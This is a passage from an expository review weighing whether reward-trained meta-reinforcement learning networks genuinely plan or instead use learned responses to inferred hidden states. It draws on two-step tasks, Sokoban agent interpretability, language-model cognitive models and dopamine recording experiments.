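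The change also made the usual analysis misleading. In the reduced task, the model-free learner showed the model-based signature in its stay probabilities, even though it never uses the transition, because of the preference it had before the trial began. When it strongly prefers one option, that option is usually the better one. After the better option, 80% of trials end in a common transition with a win or a rare transition with a loss, compared with 20% after the worse one. A planner stays in those two cases, so the learner's existing preference looks like a reaction to the latest trial. The false signature disappeared when Akam and colleagues added a term to the regression for whether the choice had been the better one.

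### Two strategies that never look ahead

That correction does not help against the other two strategies. Option A usually leads to state S₁, and option B usually leads to S₂.

The *reward-as-cue* agent remembers only which state the last trial ended in and whether it won there. That makes four possible situations, and the agent stores separate values for A and B in each, updating them by the ordinary model-free rule Q ← Q + α(r − Q). A win in S₁ is evidence that S₁ is currently the better state, and A usually leads to S₁, so A earns more than B in trials that follow a win in S₁. After many swaps, the stored values settle into four rules:

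- after a win in S₁, choose A;
- after no win in S₁, choose B;
- after a win in S₂, choose B;
- after no win in S₂, choose A.

The same rules work whichever state is better, so the agent has nothing new to learn when the better state changes. It responds to the last outcome as an animal might respond to a light or a tone.

The *latent-state* agent keeps a longer record, in the form of a probability p that S₁ is the better state. After a win in S₁ it applies Bayes' rule,

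p ← 0.8p / [0.8p + 0.2(1 − p)],

and does the equivalent for the other three outcomes. It then allows for a swap before the next trial, p ← (1 − ω)p + ω(1 − p), where ω is the chance of a swap, here one in 50. If p is above one half it chooses A, and otherwise B, apart from occasional random errors. Akam and colleagues did not simulate how the agent would learn to choose A in one condition and B in the other. They built in the response that they expected an experienced learner to arrive at.

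The table follows one sequence of three trials. All values and p start at 0.5, and the learning rate is 0.5. The reward-as-cue agent has already learned its rules. Each cell gives the choice the strategy favours next.

| What happened | Model-free values of A and B | Reward-as-cue rule | Latent-state p | Planner's values of A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chose A, rare transition to S₂, win | 0.75 and 0.50: A | B | 0.21: B | 0.55 and 0.70: B |
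| Chose B, rare transition to S₁, no win | 0.75 and 0.25: A | B | 0.08: B | 0.35 and 0.65: B |
| Chose B, common transition to S₂, no win | 0.75 and 0.13: A | A | 0.27: B | 0.28 and 0.35: B |

The last three strategies all switch away from a winning choice after the first trial and repeat a losing choice after the second. Both responses are part of the model-based signature, but only the planner used the transition probabilities to produce them. The other two already had a response to the outcome, or to the condition inferred from it.

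The reward-as-cue agent differs from the other two on the third trial. A single loss in S₂ sends it back to A, because its choice depends only on the most recent trial and not on the two earlier ones that favoured S₂. A regression that includes several past trials, like the one Miller and colleagues used, can therefore detect this strategy. The regression does not separate the latent-state agent from a planner, because the influence of earlier trials fades gradually in both.

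Forgetting also reduces the reward-as-cue agent's earnings. The last outcome points to the better state 80% of the time, so the agent's next choice is right about that often. It therefore wins on roughly 0.8 × 0.68 + 0.2 × 0.32 = 61% of trials, or a little less once the swaps are counted, which is more than the model-free learner wins but less than the planner. In Akam and colleagues' simulations, the latent-state agent's earnings did not differ significantly from the planner's. Training on reward should therefore tend to favour the latent-state strategy over reward-as-cue, but would not obviously favour planning over the latent-state strategy.

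Akam and colleagues could still tell the latent-state agent and the planner apart by fitting models to their choices. For each agent, the model of its own strategy fitted best. But the differences in fit were small, even with ten simulated sessions of 10,000 trials per agent and choices that followed one of the models exactly. An animal supplies fewer trials, its strategy will not match any model exactly, and it may mix several strategies.

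### Whether inferring a state already takes a model

One can object that the latent-state agent is not habitual. To update p, it uses the number of conditions, how often each state is rewarded in each condition, and how likely a swap is. It also treats a loss in S₁ as evidence that S₂ is the better state, even if it has not visited S₂ for some time. This information about the task lets the agent draw conclusions that its stored rewards alone would not support. Akam and colleagues accept much of this. They call the latent state "a form of world model" and compare it to the successor representation, which also approximates planning with less computation. They suggest that model-based and model-free control lie on a spectrum.

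They nevertheless distinguish the latent-state agent's strategy from model-based control, which they define by its prediction of which state will follow a chosen action. The latent-state agent has a model of the rewards and of how they change, but it does not represent which state A leads to. It chooses A when S₁ is better only because A has been rewarded in that condition.

Animal-learning tests help distinguish planning from a learned response to an inferred state, because goal-directed behaviour must adjust when an action leads to something different. An agent with a stored response to each condition can adjust when the reward moves, because its training included such changes, but it cannot adjust when its actions start leading somewhere else. The agent does infer a hidden state, so it is not a simple stimulus-response learner, but its step from state to action can still be a habit. Akam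 and colleagues suggest that much everyday expertise has this form. A commuter may once have planned the drive to work, but may now only need to recognise whether it is rush hour and take the route that works at that time.

People and monkeys also make this kind of inference in tasks where the better of two options reverses. They learn that there are two hidden conditions and use this to guide their choices. Akam and colleagues compare this inference to judging the direction of a cloud of moving dots, where the observer adds up noisy evidence for one of two answers.

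### The rival strategies and the network

Wang and colleagues tested whether two alternatives to planning, the reward-as-cue and latent-state strategies, could explain their trained network's choices. Reward-as-cue earned less than planning or the latent-state strategy and fitted the network's choices worse. In their version of the task, the last outcome identifies the better state about 88% of the time, allowing for swaps in which state is better. Reward-as-cue should therefore win on about 68% of trials, against 74% for an agent that always chose correctly. The latent-state strategy earned about as much as planning and fitted the choices about as well, and Wang and colleagues wrote in the preprint's supplement that they could not rule it out.

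In the 2018 article, the caption to the main two-step results states that the pattern of regression weights "rules out an alternative, model-free mechanism" and refers to the supplement for details. That mechanism is reward-as-cue, a strategy whose choices depend only on the last trial. The statement is correct about reward-as-cue, and it concerns the rats' data, which the network's closely resemble. However, the pattern does not rule out the latent-state strategy, which produces the same gradually fading weights, so readers could easily think the caption excludes more than it does.

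A short calculation shows why the network's choices cannot settle the matter. Suppose a planner also infers the hidden condition, as the reference planner in Wang and colleagues' analysis of prediction errors did. If p is again its probability that S₁ is better, weighting the rewards it expects in the two states by the transition probabilities gives

value of A − value of B = 0.48(2p − 1).

Only p varies in this expression. An agent with no knowledge of the transitions can therefore match the planner by learning how often to choose A at each value of p. The two agents would behave the same on every possible sequence of trials, so a larger sample would not distinguish them. Akam and colleagues could distinguish their agents only because their planner didn't infer the hidden condition. It learned the value of each state separately, so a loss in S₁ did not change its estimate of the value of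 S₂.

In a later conference abstract, *What do meta-reinforcement learning networks learn in two-stage decision-making?*, Ji-An and Mattar (2022) report training recurrent networks on a two-stage task and fitting four families of models to their choices: model-free, reward-as-cue, model-based and latent-state. The model-based and latent-state families fitted best overall, but only the latent-state model predicted trial-by-trial choice probabilities that agreed with the networks' own. This agreement grew with further training.

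Ji-An and Mattar also found that the networks' activity fell into four groups, according to which state the last trial had ended in and whether it was rewarded. The reward-as-cue agent distinguishes the same four situations. Within each group, the activity lay along a curve, and its position on the curve corresponded roughly to the probability of choosing each action. The activity thus reflected both the last trial's outcome and a graded quantity related to the next choice.

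These results suggest that such networks infer the hidden condition, and they count against a planner that learns the value of each state separately. They are weaker evidence that the networks do not know where the actions lead, because a planner that inferred the condition could have produced the same choice probabilities. The effect of extra training is still suggestive, since it would be expected if reward training gradually replaces whatever the network does early on with a direct response to the inferred condition.

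### Changing where the actions lead

Akam and colleagues considered three ways round the problem. Researchers could limit training so that subjects have no time to learn the regularity, but this rules out the large data sets that recordings need. They could accept that behaviour is ambiguous and look to neural data. Or they could change the task so that the transitions occasionally reverse, with A then leading mostly to S₂ and B mostly to S₁.

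The reversal works because it brings back the quantity that dropped out of the calculation above. Let t be the probability that A leads to S₁, and 1 − t the probability that B does. With the rewards of Wang and colleagues' task,

value of A − value of B = 0.8(2t − 1)(2p − 1).

When t falls from 0.8 to 0.2, the sign flips, and the right choice at every p becomes the wrong one. Suppose the transitions reverse while S₁ remains the better state. A latent-state agent that has only experienced the old transitions keeps choosing A, which now takes it to S₂ four times in five. It wins on 26% of trials, fewer than if it chose at random. Its losses in S₂ do not correct the mistake, because it treats each one as further evidence that S₁ is better and so chooses A again. A simple model-free learner eventually stops choosing A because A is now rewarded less often. A planner that keeps updating its estimate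 of the transitions can learn from which state it reaches, whether or not it wins there. If it allows for a 2.5% chance of a reversal on each trial, about three unexpected arrivals in S₂ in a row make a reversal the more likely explanation.

The transition probabilities stayed the same throughout the training and testing of Wang and colleagues' network. If they were now reversed and the network adapted with its weights frozen, that would be strong evidence that it tracks where its actions lead. Failure to adapt would be only weak evidence against planning, because a network that plans could also have the transition probabilities fixed in its weights if they never changed during training.

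Training a network with reversals from the start avoids this, but the network then has four hidden conditions to learn instead of two. The right response is A if S₁ is better and A leads to S₁, or if neither holds, and B in the other two conditions. Akam and colleagues point out that a pure latent-state strategy becomes considerably more complicated here, since it has to combine where the rewards have been with which actions led where. But it still requires only four stored responses, and a network that trains for millions of trials might learn them. To test for this, one could withhold one of the four conditions during training, such as the one where S₂ is better and A leads to S₂, and present it for the first time with the weights frozen. An agent that estimates rewards and transitions separately and then combines them should choose A, while an agent that relies on stored responses would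 have none for this condition.

In *The Anterior Cingulate Cortex Predicts Future States to Mediate Model-Based Action Selection*, Akam, Rodrigues-Vaz and colleagues (2021) ran the version with unannounced reversals in mice. *Discovering cognitive strategies with tiny recurrent neural networks* describes the task and the resulting data. The links between actions and states swap abruptly after a number of trials, and so do the reward probabilities of the two states. The design is meant both to prevent habits that resemble planning and to help separate predictions of the next state from predictions of reward in neural activity.

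The data set contains 230,237 trials from 17 mice, about 13,500 per mouse, compared with about 200 per person in the usual experiment. Having so many trials makes model fitting far more reliable. The reversals in the task make a stored response less likely, but they don't rule it out, because each mouse has plenty of trials in which to learn responses to all four hidden conditions.

A planner can also behave like a model-free learner in this task. After the first trial in the table above, a planner that judged transitions only by the latest one would expect A to lead to S₂. It would value A at 0.75 and B at 0.70, so it would repeat its choice. In Akam and colleagues' 2015 simulations, planners that revised their transition estimates quickly showed less of the model-based signature and a stronger general effect of winning. An animal that has experienced many reversals could therefore be planning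 even if its model-based signature is weak.

A version for networks uses reversals that an input announces. Moskovitz, Miller and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified Theory of Dual-Process Control*, a group that includes Botvinick, trained an agent made of two recurrent networks. One of them has noisy connections, and training pushes it towards a simple policy, π₀. The other produces the policy π that the agent acts on, and pays a cost for departing from the simple one. The agent maximises

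E[R] − λ[L(π₀) + L(π|π₀)],

where R is reward, L(π₀) measures the complexity of the simple policy, L(π|π₀) how far the acting policy departs from it, and λ the weight of both costs. In a navigation task, the simple network learned to ignore the cue for the current goal, and when Moskovitz and colleagues removed the other network, the agent always headed for the goal that had come up more often in training.

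The published version of this work, *Understanding dual process cognition via the minimum description length principle*, states that its two-step task included explicitly cued reversals of the transitions. The cue makes the task a weaker test of planning than the mouse version, because an agent that sees which way the transitions run only has to infer which state is better. It can then learn one response for each combination of inferred state and cue. The cue does test whether a network uses information about transitions at all, which the version with fixed transitions cannot show. A network under pressure to be simple might well ignore the cue, as the simple network ignored the goal cue in navigation.

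### Recent comparisons on people's choices

Wang and colleagues' network is like an animal trained for a long time on a task with two distinct conditions. People in the original two-step task instead face four options whose reward probabilities drift separately. Akam and colleagues built a latent-state agent for that version. It assumed that one second-stage state pays off 62.5% of the time and the other 37.5%, and its choices closely resembled a planner's. But they doubted that this strategy explains most of the human results, because participants learn the task's structure from instructions and do only about 200 trials. Further training may change this. People's seemingly model-based choices withstood a demanding second task only after substantial extra practice, which Akam and colleagues suggest could mark a shift from planning to a learned response to an inferred state.

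Recent studies of human data have mostly compared other rivals. Garrido-Pérez, Lemoine and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Effort in the Two-Step Task*, fitted models to the choices of 23 people who did the task with fixed transitions. Their main candidates came from active inference, a theory in which an agent chooses the action with the lowest *expected free energy*. For a second-stage choice this is

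G(a) = −E[ln p(o|C)] − E[D(beliefs after o ‖ beliefs before)].

The first term is low when the action is likely to bring a preferred outcome o, where C stands for the agent's preferences. The second uses D, a measure of how far the outcome would shift the agent's beliefs about the odds of reward, so G falls as an action becomes more informative. The agent computes G at the first stage by weighting the second-stage values by the transition probabilities, so it is a planner that also favors uncertain options. The researchers combined this agent with a model of reaction times and compared four variants with a hybrid of model-based and model-free learning.

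The active-inference family fitted about 90% of participants better than the hybrid did, but Garrido-Pérez and colleagues could not establish which active-inference variant was right. BIC, which penalises extra parameters more heavily than AIC, favoured two simpler variants, while AIC favoured the fullest. When they simulated data from the fullest variant, the fitting procedure often attributed the data to one of the simpler ones. An earlier study they build on found active inference better than the hybrid in two of four data sets and about equal in the others, and reported compelling evidence of directed exploration.

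That would be a sign of information-seeking that the usual stay-probability analysis misses, but the exploration term is not the only source of the better fit. The active-inference models also use different rules to learn from outcomes and let beliefs about options fade over time. The information term also differs from the value of information defined earlier, because it adds value to actions that shift beliefs even on the last trial, when new knowledge can no longer increase reward. An agent that followed it could give up reward for information that serves no further goal.

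*Discovering Structurally Plausible and Interpretable Cognitive Models with Large Language Models* (Kwon, Seo and Lee, 2026) used a far larger sample, 548 people with 200 trials each. A language model wrote candidate models as short programs, and the researchers selected those that best balanced accurate prediction of choices against complexity. They scored the final models by BIC, where lower is better, on participants held out of the search. A simplified model-free learner scored 257.9 and a simplified hybrid with planning scored 255.2, so adding planning improved the score only slightly. The discovered models scored about 221, whether the search started from the model-free learner or the hybrid.

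The standard models evidently miss much of what people do in this task. We can't tell from the scores what they miss, because Kwon and colleagues' programs may include planning, whichever model the search started from. Neither they nor Garrido-Pérez and colleagues included a latent-state model among the candidates. So a better fit for one planner over another, or for a discovered program over the hybrid, is not evidence against Akam and colleagues' suggestion that these choices could be a learned response to an inferred state.

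## Tests with changed goals, and what is inside trained networks

A latent-state agent can match a planner in the two-step task because it needs only a few stored responses. This strategy fails when there are more conditions than an agent could meet in training. Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues describe such a task in the supplement to *Prefrontal Cortex as a Meta-Reinforcement Learning System*, the 2018 preprint of their theory. This task is the closest their work comes to the outcome devaluation tests of animal learning.

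### A new set of rewards in every episode

The task has 32 states, and the network's actions move it between them. The links between states never change, so the outer loop can build the whole map into the weights during training. But the program reshuffles the rewards among the states for every episode and gives the network the new assignment as part of its input. The 128-unit network then has five time steps to compute before it takes five actions.

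After training, the network earned close to the maximum on reward assignments it had not been trained on, and it outperformed the alternatives Wang and colleagues compared it with. It can't have done this by memorizing a response to each assignment, because even if each state had only two possible reward values, there would be 2³², or about 4.3 billion, possible assignments.

An exact solution works backwards from the last move. Let Vₖ(s) be the most an agent can expect to earn from state s with k moves left. Then

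Vₖ(s) = maxₐ Σₛ′ p(s′|s,a) [r(s′) + Vₖ₋₁(s′)], with V₀ = 0.

V₁ depends only on the rewards one move away, V₂ on those rewards and V₁, and so on, so five rounds give the best first move. Five steps of pondering would allow one round per step. The network may have worked this way, but the reward it collected can't show that it did.

Near-optimal earnings do count against the successor representation, a method that needs less computation and multiplies stored expectations of future visits by the current rewards. Those expectations depend on how the agent behaved while learning them. Suppose going left leads to a junction with exits worth 10 and 0, and going right leads to a junction where both exits are worth 6. If the agent learned its expectations while choosing exits at random, it values left at 5 and right at 6, so it goes right, even though it could earn 10 by going left. Such an agent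 responds to changed rewards immediately, but often makes the wrong choice.

Wang and colleagues also found that the network's value estimates and planned actions had formed before the first move, as one would expect if it had worked out a route during the pondering steps rather than reacted to each state on arrival. But the reward assignment and the fixed map already determine the best route, so activity that merely preserved the input would carry much information about the coming moves. Mikulik and colleagues ran into a similar problem when they could read the optimal agent's counts from untrained networks. To show that a network uses a plan, researchers have to alter the plan in its activity and see whether its moves change.

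The network meets the behavioural criterion for goal-directed action that concerns outcomes, because its choices changed when the value of the states changed, without any new trial and error. Unlike Adams's animals, which had presumably never known the food to make them ill, the network met a new set of rewards in every training episode, and training favoured whatever use of the reward input earned more. So reward training can produce behaviour that follows the current value of outcomes if the family of tasks demands it. We can't infer that the networks from the two-step simulation would do the same, since their training never required it.

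The criterion about the link between action and outcome remains untested, because the map was the same in training and testing. If one connection in the map changed, a network with the old map in its weights would presumably plan a route that no longer existed. A fair test would vary the map between training episodes, give the network both the map and the rewards, and then test it on new combinations of the two with its weights frozen. A network that had only learned routes through one map could not pass.

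The task also does not test information-seeking. The network knows the map from training and the rewards from its input, so no move can give it information that would improve a later one. The task could test this if the rewards were hidden until the network used one of its five moves to reveal them. If an informed network earns x per move and an uninformed one earns y, looking first is worthwhile when 4x > 5y, meaning that the information raises earnings per move by more than a quarter. This increase would have to vary between episodes, or the network could simply learn to look first every time.

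### Two-stage choices with a changing goal

Researchers have also compared meta-RL networks with people when goals change. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *On the Reliability and Generalizability of Brain-inspired Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, used data from 82 people who made two successive choices on each trial to reach a coloured token. Any token paid on some trials, while on others only tokens of an announced colour did, and that colour changed from trial to trial. The probability that an action led to its usual state was sometimes 90% and sometimes 50%.

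A model-free learner does badly when the colour keeps changing, because its stored values refer to earlier goals. A planner does badly when actions have unpredictable results, because its predictions about the next state are often wrong. Someone who adapts well should therefore plan more when the colour keeps changing than when results are unpredictable.

Kim and colleagues' meta-RL network had 256 LSTM units and received the current state and goal along with its previous action and reward. They trained it in two ways. In *goal matching*, it earned the task's rewards, as in Wang and colleagues' simulations. In *policy matching*, it earned the most when both of its choices on a trial matched a particular person's, less when only one did, and the least when neither did. They also used both methods to train a double DQN, a standard deep reinforcement learning network, here without memory.

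The other competitor was a hybrid that the researchers call prefrontal RL. It contains a planner and a model-free learner, estimates how reliable each one's recent predictions have been, and gives more control to the more reliable one on each trial. The baseline version sorts prediction errors by a fixed threshold, while an adaptive version groups them according to their changing distribution. The researchers fitted both versions to people's choices by policy matching.

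The meta-RL network fitted to people by policy matching predicted their choices better than any other model, with the hybrid next. Kim and colleagues then asked whether the fitted models responded to the task as people did. They measured how strongly the goal and the uncertainty of the transitions affected the quality of each person's choices, then measured the same effects in the choices each fitted model made when it did the task itself. Across the 82 people, only the adaptive hybrid's effects matched people's. The meta-RL network's effects correlated significantly with people's in some cases, but negatively, so when the goal strongly affected a person's choices, it tended to have a weak effect on the network fitted to that person.

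This is a serious problem for any argument from similar choices to similar mechanisms. The network fit the choices best but did not reproduce how people responded to the features that separate planning from habit. It may have learned regularities in a person's sequence of choices without learning what the person was trying to get. That would not be surprising, since it had only about 400 trials per person to learn from.

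Kim and colleagues next ran all six models on ten two-stage tasks, in which the transition probabilities stayed fixed, drifted, switched abruptly, or both drifted and switched. They ran 82 copies of each model on each task, for a total of 4,920 simulations. A model failed a task if it did not earn significantly more than an agent choosing at random. The rewards in the table are normalised.

| Model | What its training used | Tasks where it beat chance | Reward on those tasks |
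|---|---|---|---|
| Double DQN | reward, or people's choices | 0 of 10 | none |
| Meta-RL | people's choices | 4 of 10 | 0.35 to 0.59 |
| Meta-RL | reward | 6 of 10 | 0.36 to 0.55 |
| Hybrid, baseline | people's choices | 6 of 10 | 0.36 to 0.71 |
| Hybrid, adaptive | people's choices | 9 of 10 | 0.38 to 0.71 |

The comparison was uneven. According to the supplement, the models that learned from reward trained on all ten tasks before the test, whereas the models fitted to people had learned from only one. Reward-trained meta-RL therefore had more experience than the fitted models. It still scored lower than the baseline hybrid on five of the six tasks that both solved, and the same on the sixth. But the hybrid had a planner from the start and kept its learning rules when its parameters were frozen, while meta-RL had to develop its learning procedure from reward. The results don't show whether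 longer training would have let meta-RL match the hybrid.

All six models failed the first of the ten tasks, which corresponds to Daw and colleagues' original design. Their failure probably has more to do with the task than with the models, since Akam and colleagues found that even a planner tuned for reward gained almost nothing on it. Kim and colleagues caution that their results do not mean deep reinforcement learning cannot generalise.

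The changing colours are a weaker test of planning than the 32 states. The goal was part of the input and there were only a few possible goals, so a network could learn a separate response for each. Even success with an entirely new goal would not show how the network reached it. *Importance of prefrontal meta control in human-like reinforcement learning* (Lee, Leibo and colleagues, 2022), a review co-written by one of Wang's co-authors, cites a model-free algorithm that reached goals that were not in its training, without learning a model or planning.

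### Plans inside a Sokoban agent

Evidence about how a network works has to come from examining its internals. In Sokoban, a player pushes boxes around a grid onto marked squares. The player can't pull them, so a box in a corner stays there, and one careless push early on can make the puzzle unsolvable. The game is therefore a common benchmark for planning.

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied DRC, an agent introduced by Guez and colleagues, in three stages. DRC is a generic recurrent agent trained with model-free reinforcement learning, and it has no built-in search procedure.

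Bush and colleagues first trained probes, which are simple classifiers that learn to predict some fact from a network's activity, such as which way a box will go next. If a probe can predict moves that the agent has not yet made, the activity contains something like a plan. The researchers then studied how these plans formed in the agent's activity. Finally, they altered the activity that represented a plan and found that the agent's behaviour changed as a result. The interventions matter most, because a probe may find information that the network never uses. Bush and colleagues describe their results as the first mechanistic evidence that model-free agents can learn to plan.

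The plans appeared in training when the agent began to benefit from extra computation before acting. Extra time with the same board can help a network that is still improving a plan, but should do little for one that only reacts to the board. Wang and colleagues' network had a fixed number of pondering steps, and varying that number would be a simple way to run the same check.

Bush and colleagues concluded from a qualitative analysis that the agent's procedure closely resembles a parallelised bidirectional search, which extends many partial routes at once, working forwards from the present position and backwards from the goal until the two meet. This greatly reduces the number of sequences to consider. With four options at each step and a solution ten steps long, a forward search may have to consider 4¹⁰, or about a million, sequences, while two five-step searches consider 2 × 4⁵, or 2,048,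 in total.

Here a model-free outer loop produced a form of search. This makes the general claim of Wang and colleagues more plausible, but it doesn't show what their own networks did. A Sokoban agent that cannot look ahead will get stuck, so training puts strong pressure on it to plan. The two-step task puts no such pressure on a network, because a learned response to the inferred condition earns just as much reward as planning.

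Sokoban also partly tests changed links between actions and outcomes. The walls and boxes are in new places in each puzzle, so the same push may move a box in one puzzle and do nothing in another. However, the rules of pushing never change. The agent can also see the whole layout, so it doesn't need to explore, and its planning isn't evidence of information-seeking.

### Deciding when to think

The five pondering steps in the 32-state task carried no penalty, and the network could not choose to take more or fewer. For an animal, thinking takes time that it could spend on something else. In *A recurrent network model of planning explains hippocampal replay and human behavior* (2024), Jensen, Hennequin and Mattar built a meta-RL agent that has to decide when thinking is worthwhile.

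The agent's recurrent network represents the prefrontal cortex. Besides acting, the agent can perform a *rollout*, sampling a sequence of imagined actions from its own policy. The result feeds back into the network, making the agent more likely to carry out the sequence if it ends well and less likely if it ends badly. These adjustments change the network's activity but not its weights, so the agent learns in the inner loop from both imagined and real experience.

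A rollout is worthwhile only if it improves the next choices enough to make up for the time it takes. Suppose that the correct turn in a maze earns a reward of 1 and that the time spent on one rollout reduces reward by 0.1. In an unfamiliar spot, a rollout might raise the agent's chance of turning the correct way from 50% to 80%, which adds 0.3 to its expected reward and more than makes up for the time. In a spot where the agent already turns the correct way 95% of the time, a rollout can add at most 0.05, so it isn't worthwhile. An agent that weighs its time in this way would plan less as a route becomes familiar, much as practice turns goal-directed actions into habits in animals.

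The trained agent learned to plan when planning was useful. According to *A recurrent network model of planning with replays*, a University of Bristol talk abstract on this model, this accounts for variation in how long people think before they act. The agent also spent more time deliberating in novel situations. The model matches people better in this respect than Wang and colleagues' two-step network, which could not vary how long it took. Jensen and colleagues also compared the rollouts with neural recordings from rats in a similar maze.

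Jensen and colleagues built the ability to imagine action sequences into their agent, and reward training taught it a policy for using that ability. Bush and colleagues' Sokoban agent learned the search itself through training. The Sokoban result is therefore stronger evidence that reward can create planning, while Jensen and colleagues' result is more relevant to why an agent that can plan sometimes doesn't.

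Choosing a rollout also resembles seeking information, since in both cases the agent gives up time in order to choose better later. But a rollout only works out the consequences of what the agent already knows, so it will be wrong if that knowledge is out of date. A rollout has no value under the definition of the value of information that counts only what an agent might observe.

The agent might make that trade-off during training or at the moment of choice. If it does so during training, it might simply follow a learned rule to think first in unfamiliar places, without weighing the benefit against the penalty. To test this, one could vary the penalty for a rollout between episodes, tell the agent the penalty in advance, and then freeze its weights and test it on penalties it had never met. If it kept thinking in new places when the penalty outweighed the benefit, it would be deliberating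 out of habit.

### Language models

Language models are an obvious next candidate because they can do a psychology experiment if someone describes it in words. They use the instructions and the outcomes of earlier trials to make the next choice with frozen weights, much as Wang and colleagues' networks do within an episode, but they are trained very differently.

The best-known model built for this purpose is Centaur, which Binz and colleagues published in 2025. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-70B, a language model with 70 billion parameters, on Psych-101, a collection of 10.7 million choices that more than 60,000 people made in 160 experiments. The experiments include bandit tasks and Markov decision processes, the formal class that includes the two-step task. Centaur predicted the choices of new participants better than models that psychologists designed for the individual experiments.

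Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, repeated this training with fourteen smaller models, from 135 million to 14 billion parameters. They scored each model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the person's actual choice, so a lower score is better. Their smallest Qwen3 model, with 0.6 billion parameters, scored 0.731 before training on human choices and 0.528 afterwards. These scores correspond roughly to giving the person's choice a probability of 48% and 59%. With a suitable training set-up, a model of this size matched their reproduction of Centaur.

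A model trained on Psych-101 might well show the model-based signature in a two-step task, but this would be weak evidence about what reward training can do. Training adjusts its weights only to predict human responses better, and does not reward it for outcomes in the task. If the people in the data planned, a good predictor will produce choices that look planned, whatever process it uses. Kim and colleagues' policy matching had the same weakness on a smaller scale, because it rewarded their network for copying a person.

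The original training on text is a problem even without any human choice data. Before Oh and Gobet's further training, the largest Qwen3 model scored 0.647 and the smallest 0.731 (lower is better), so the larger model already predicted people's choices better from what it had learned from text. That text was written by people who plan and who describe their own and others' plans, and it may include articles explaining what a planner should do after a rare transition in the two-step task. A language model that switches after a rare win could have worked out where its choices lead, or it could be following a description of the right answer.

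Oh and Gobet found that their models use what happens in an experiment. When they replaced the details of stimuli and feedback with generic placeholders but left the record of past choices, the models lost 75.7% of what they had learned and fell below chance, so they cannot have relied only on patterns in the choices. This is weak evidence about how the models use the feedback, since a model-free learner, a latent-state agent and a planner all depend on it too.

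The skill also transfers unevenly to experiments from outside the training collection. On 18 of these, only three of the fourteen models did better than the best model with no training on human choices. Oh and Gobet do not regard their models as theories of cognition, because the models do not specify a mechanism. They propose using the models to estimate how much of people's behaviour in an experiment is predictable, and so how much a theory of cognition still has to explain.

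Companies and researchers now also train language models by reward, and Bush and colleagues mention the planning and reasoning abilities that emerge from this training as one reason to study their Sokoban agent. An experiment that gives one of these models the two-step task would have to test it before and after reward training, since only the difference could be due to reward. The task would also need new rules, so that the model could not have read how to solve it. Even then, reward might have taught the model only when to use a way of planning it had already learned from text.

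## Evidence from recordings and interventions in brains

Kim and colleagues' network predicted people's choices without responding to goals as people did, so similar behaviour is a poor guide to what happens in a brain. The theory also makes claims that experimenters can test by recording from neurons or interfering with them:

1. *Fast learning does not need synaptic change.* In a trained animal, blocking change in prefrontal synapses should leave learning within a task intact, while silencing prefrontal activity should disrupt it.
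2. *Dopamine training builds the fast learner.* Disturbing dopamine bursts early in training should hinder the model-based pattern in the two-step task and one-trial learning in Harlow's.
3. *Dopamine signals get their knowledge of the task from the prefrontal cortex.* Silencing that cortex, or the parts of the striatum connected to it, should remove the model-based part of the signals.

Wang and colleagues state the second and third predictions themselves. The first follows from their simulations, in which the networks learned with frozen weights.

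Two rival accounts explain much of the same data. In the standard account, dopamine changes synapses in the striatum quickly enough to produce trial-by-trial learning. In the other, the prefrontal cortex or the hippocampus represents the hidden condition of the task, and dopamine neurons compute their errors from the values of these conditions. It leaves open how the brain came to represent the conditions, and it does not require dopamine to have taught the brain these representations.

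### Dopamine responses to inferred values

Bromberg-Martin and colleagues had monkeys look at one target at a time, on the left or right of a screen. They found that once a monkey had learned that the reward for one target had changed, its dopamine response to the other target changed too.

Wang and colleagues turned this into a task with four steps per trial: fixation, target, eye movement and reward. The reward was 1 for looking at the rewarded target, 0 for looking at the other, and −1 for an invalid response. The targets had a 50% chance of swapping roles at the start of each five-trial episode. The researchers trained the network for 100,000 episodes, froze its weights, and then ran 1,200 more episodes to measure its prediction errors when the target appeared on the first two trials.

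Suppose the left target has been the rewarded one, but looking at it has just brought no reward. An agent that knows the targets' rewards swap together now expects a reward of 1 from the right target and 0 from the left. Before either target appears, it expects 0.5, since each is equally likely to appear. If the right target appears, the prediction error is therefore +0.5 (ignoring discounting and later trials). An agent with only stored values still has a value of 0 for the right target, so the target's appearance produces a negative error.

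The network's errors followed the first pattern, and its activity showed why. The activity clustered according to which target was currently rewarded, and after a swap it had already moved to the other cluster by the start of the next trial, before any target appeared.

Dopamine neurons in the monkeys responded less strongly to an inferred change than to one the monkeys had experienced, but the network's prediction errors showed no such difference. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this mismatch and point to recordings from the lateral habenula, a region that influences dopamine neurons, in other monkeys doing the same task. In those monkeys, the responses to inferred and experienced changes were much more alike, and so were the reaction times. But a weaker response to inferred changes would also be expected if dopamine neurons combined inferred values with stored ones.

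The hidden-condition account predicts the same errors, so the match does not favour meta-RL over it. The simulation does suggest a possible origin for the representation of hidden conditions, since the network developed one through reward training alone.

### Dopamine as a signal within the trial

In Wang and colleagues' theory, dopamine could serve as the networks' reward input in addition to its slower effect on synapses. That would change how we interpret experiments in which researchers switch dopamine neurons on or off and the animal then chooses differently.

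In an experiment by Stopper and colleagues, rats chose between a lever that always gave a small reward and a risky lever that sometimes gave a large one. When the experimenters suppressed dopamine activity as the food from one lever arrived, the rats chose that lever less often. Triggering dopamine release when the risky lever gave no food made them choose it more often.

In the simulated version, the safe option gave a reward of 1. The risky option gave a reward of 4 with a probability of 0.5 in some episodes and 0.125 in others, so its average reward was 2 or 0.5. Each episode began with five forced choices of each option, followed by 20 free choices. Wang and colleagues used their modified model, in which a second LSTM network chooses the actions and receives the prediction error.

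After about 67,000 training episodes with normal reward prediction errors, Wang and colleagues froze the weights and altered the errors reaching the action network. They subtracted 4 when the risky option was rewarded, subtracted 1 when the network chose the safe option, or added 1 when the risky option failed. Subtracting 4 after a reward of 4 leaves roughly the error that a failure would have produced, so the action network received little evidence of the reward. Its preferences shifted much as the rats' had.

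On the standard account, the altered dopamine signal changes the synapses that determine the choice. No weights changed in the simulation, so the same shift in preference can also come from changes in neural activity alone. Stopper and colleagues' data fit both explanations. One could distinguish them by blocking synaptic change while manipulating dopamine and testing whether the rats' preferences still shifted.

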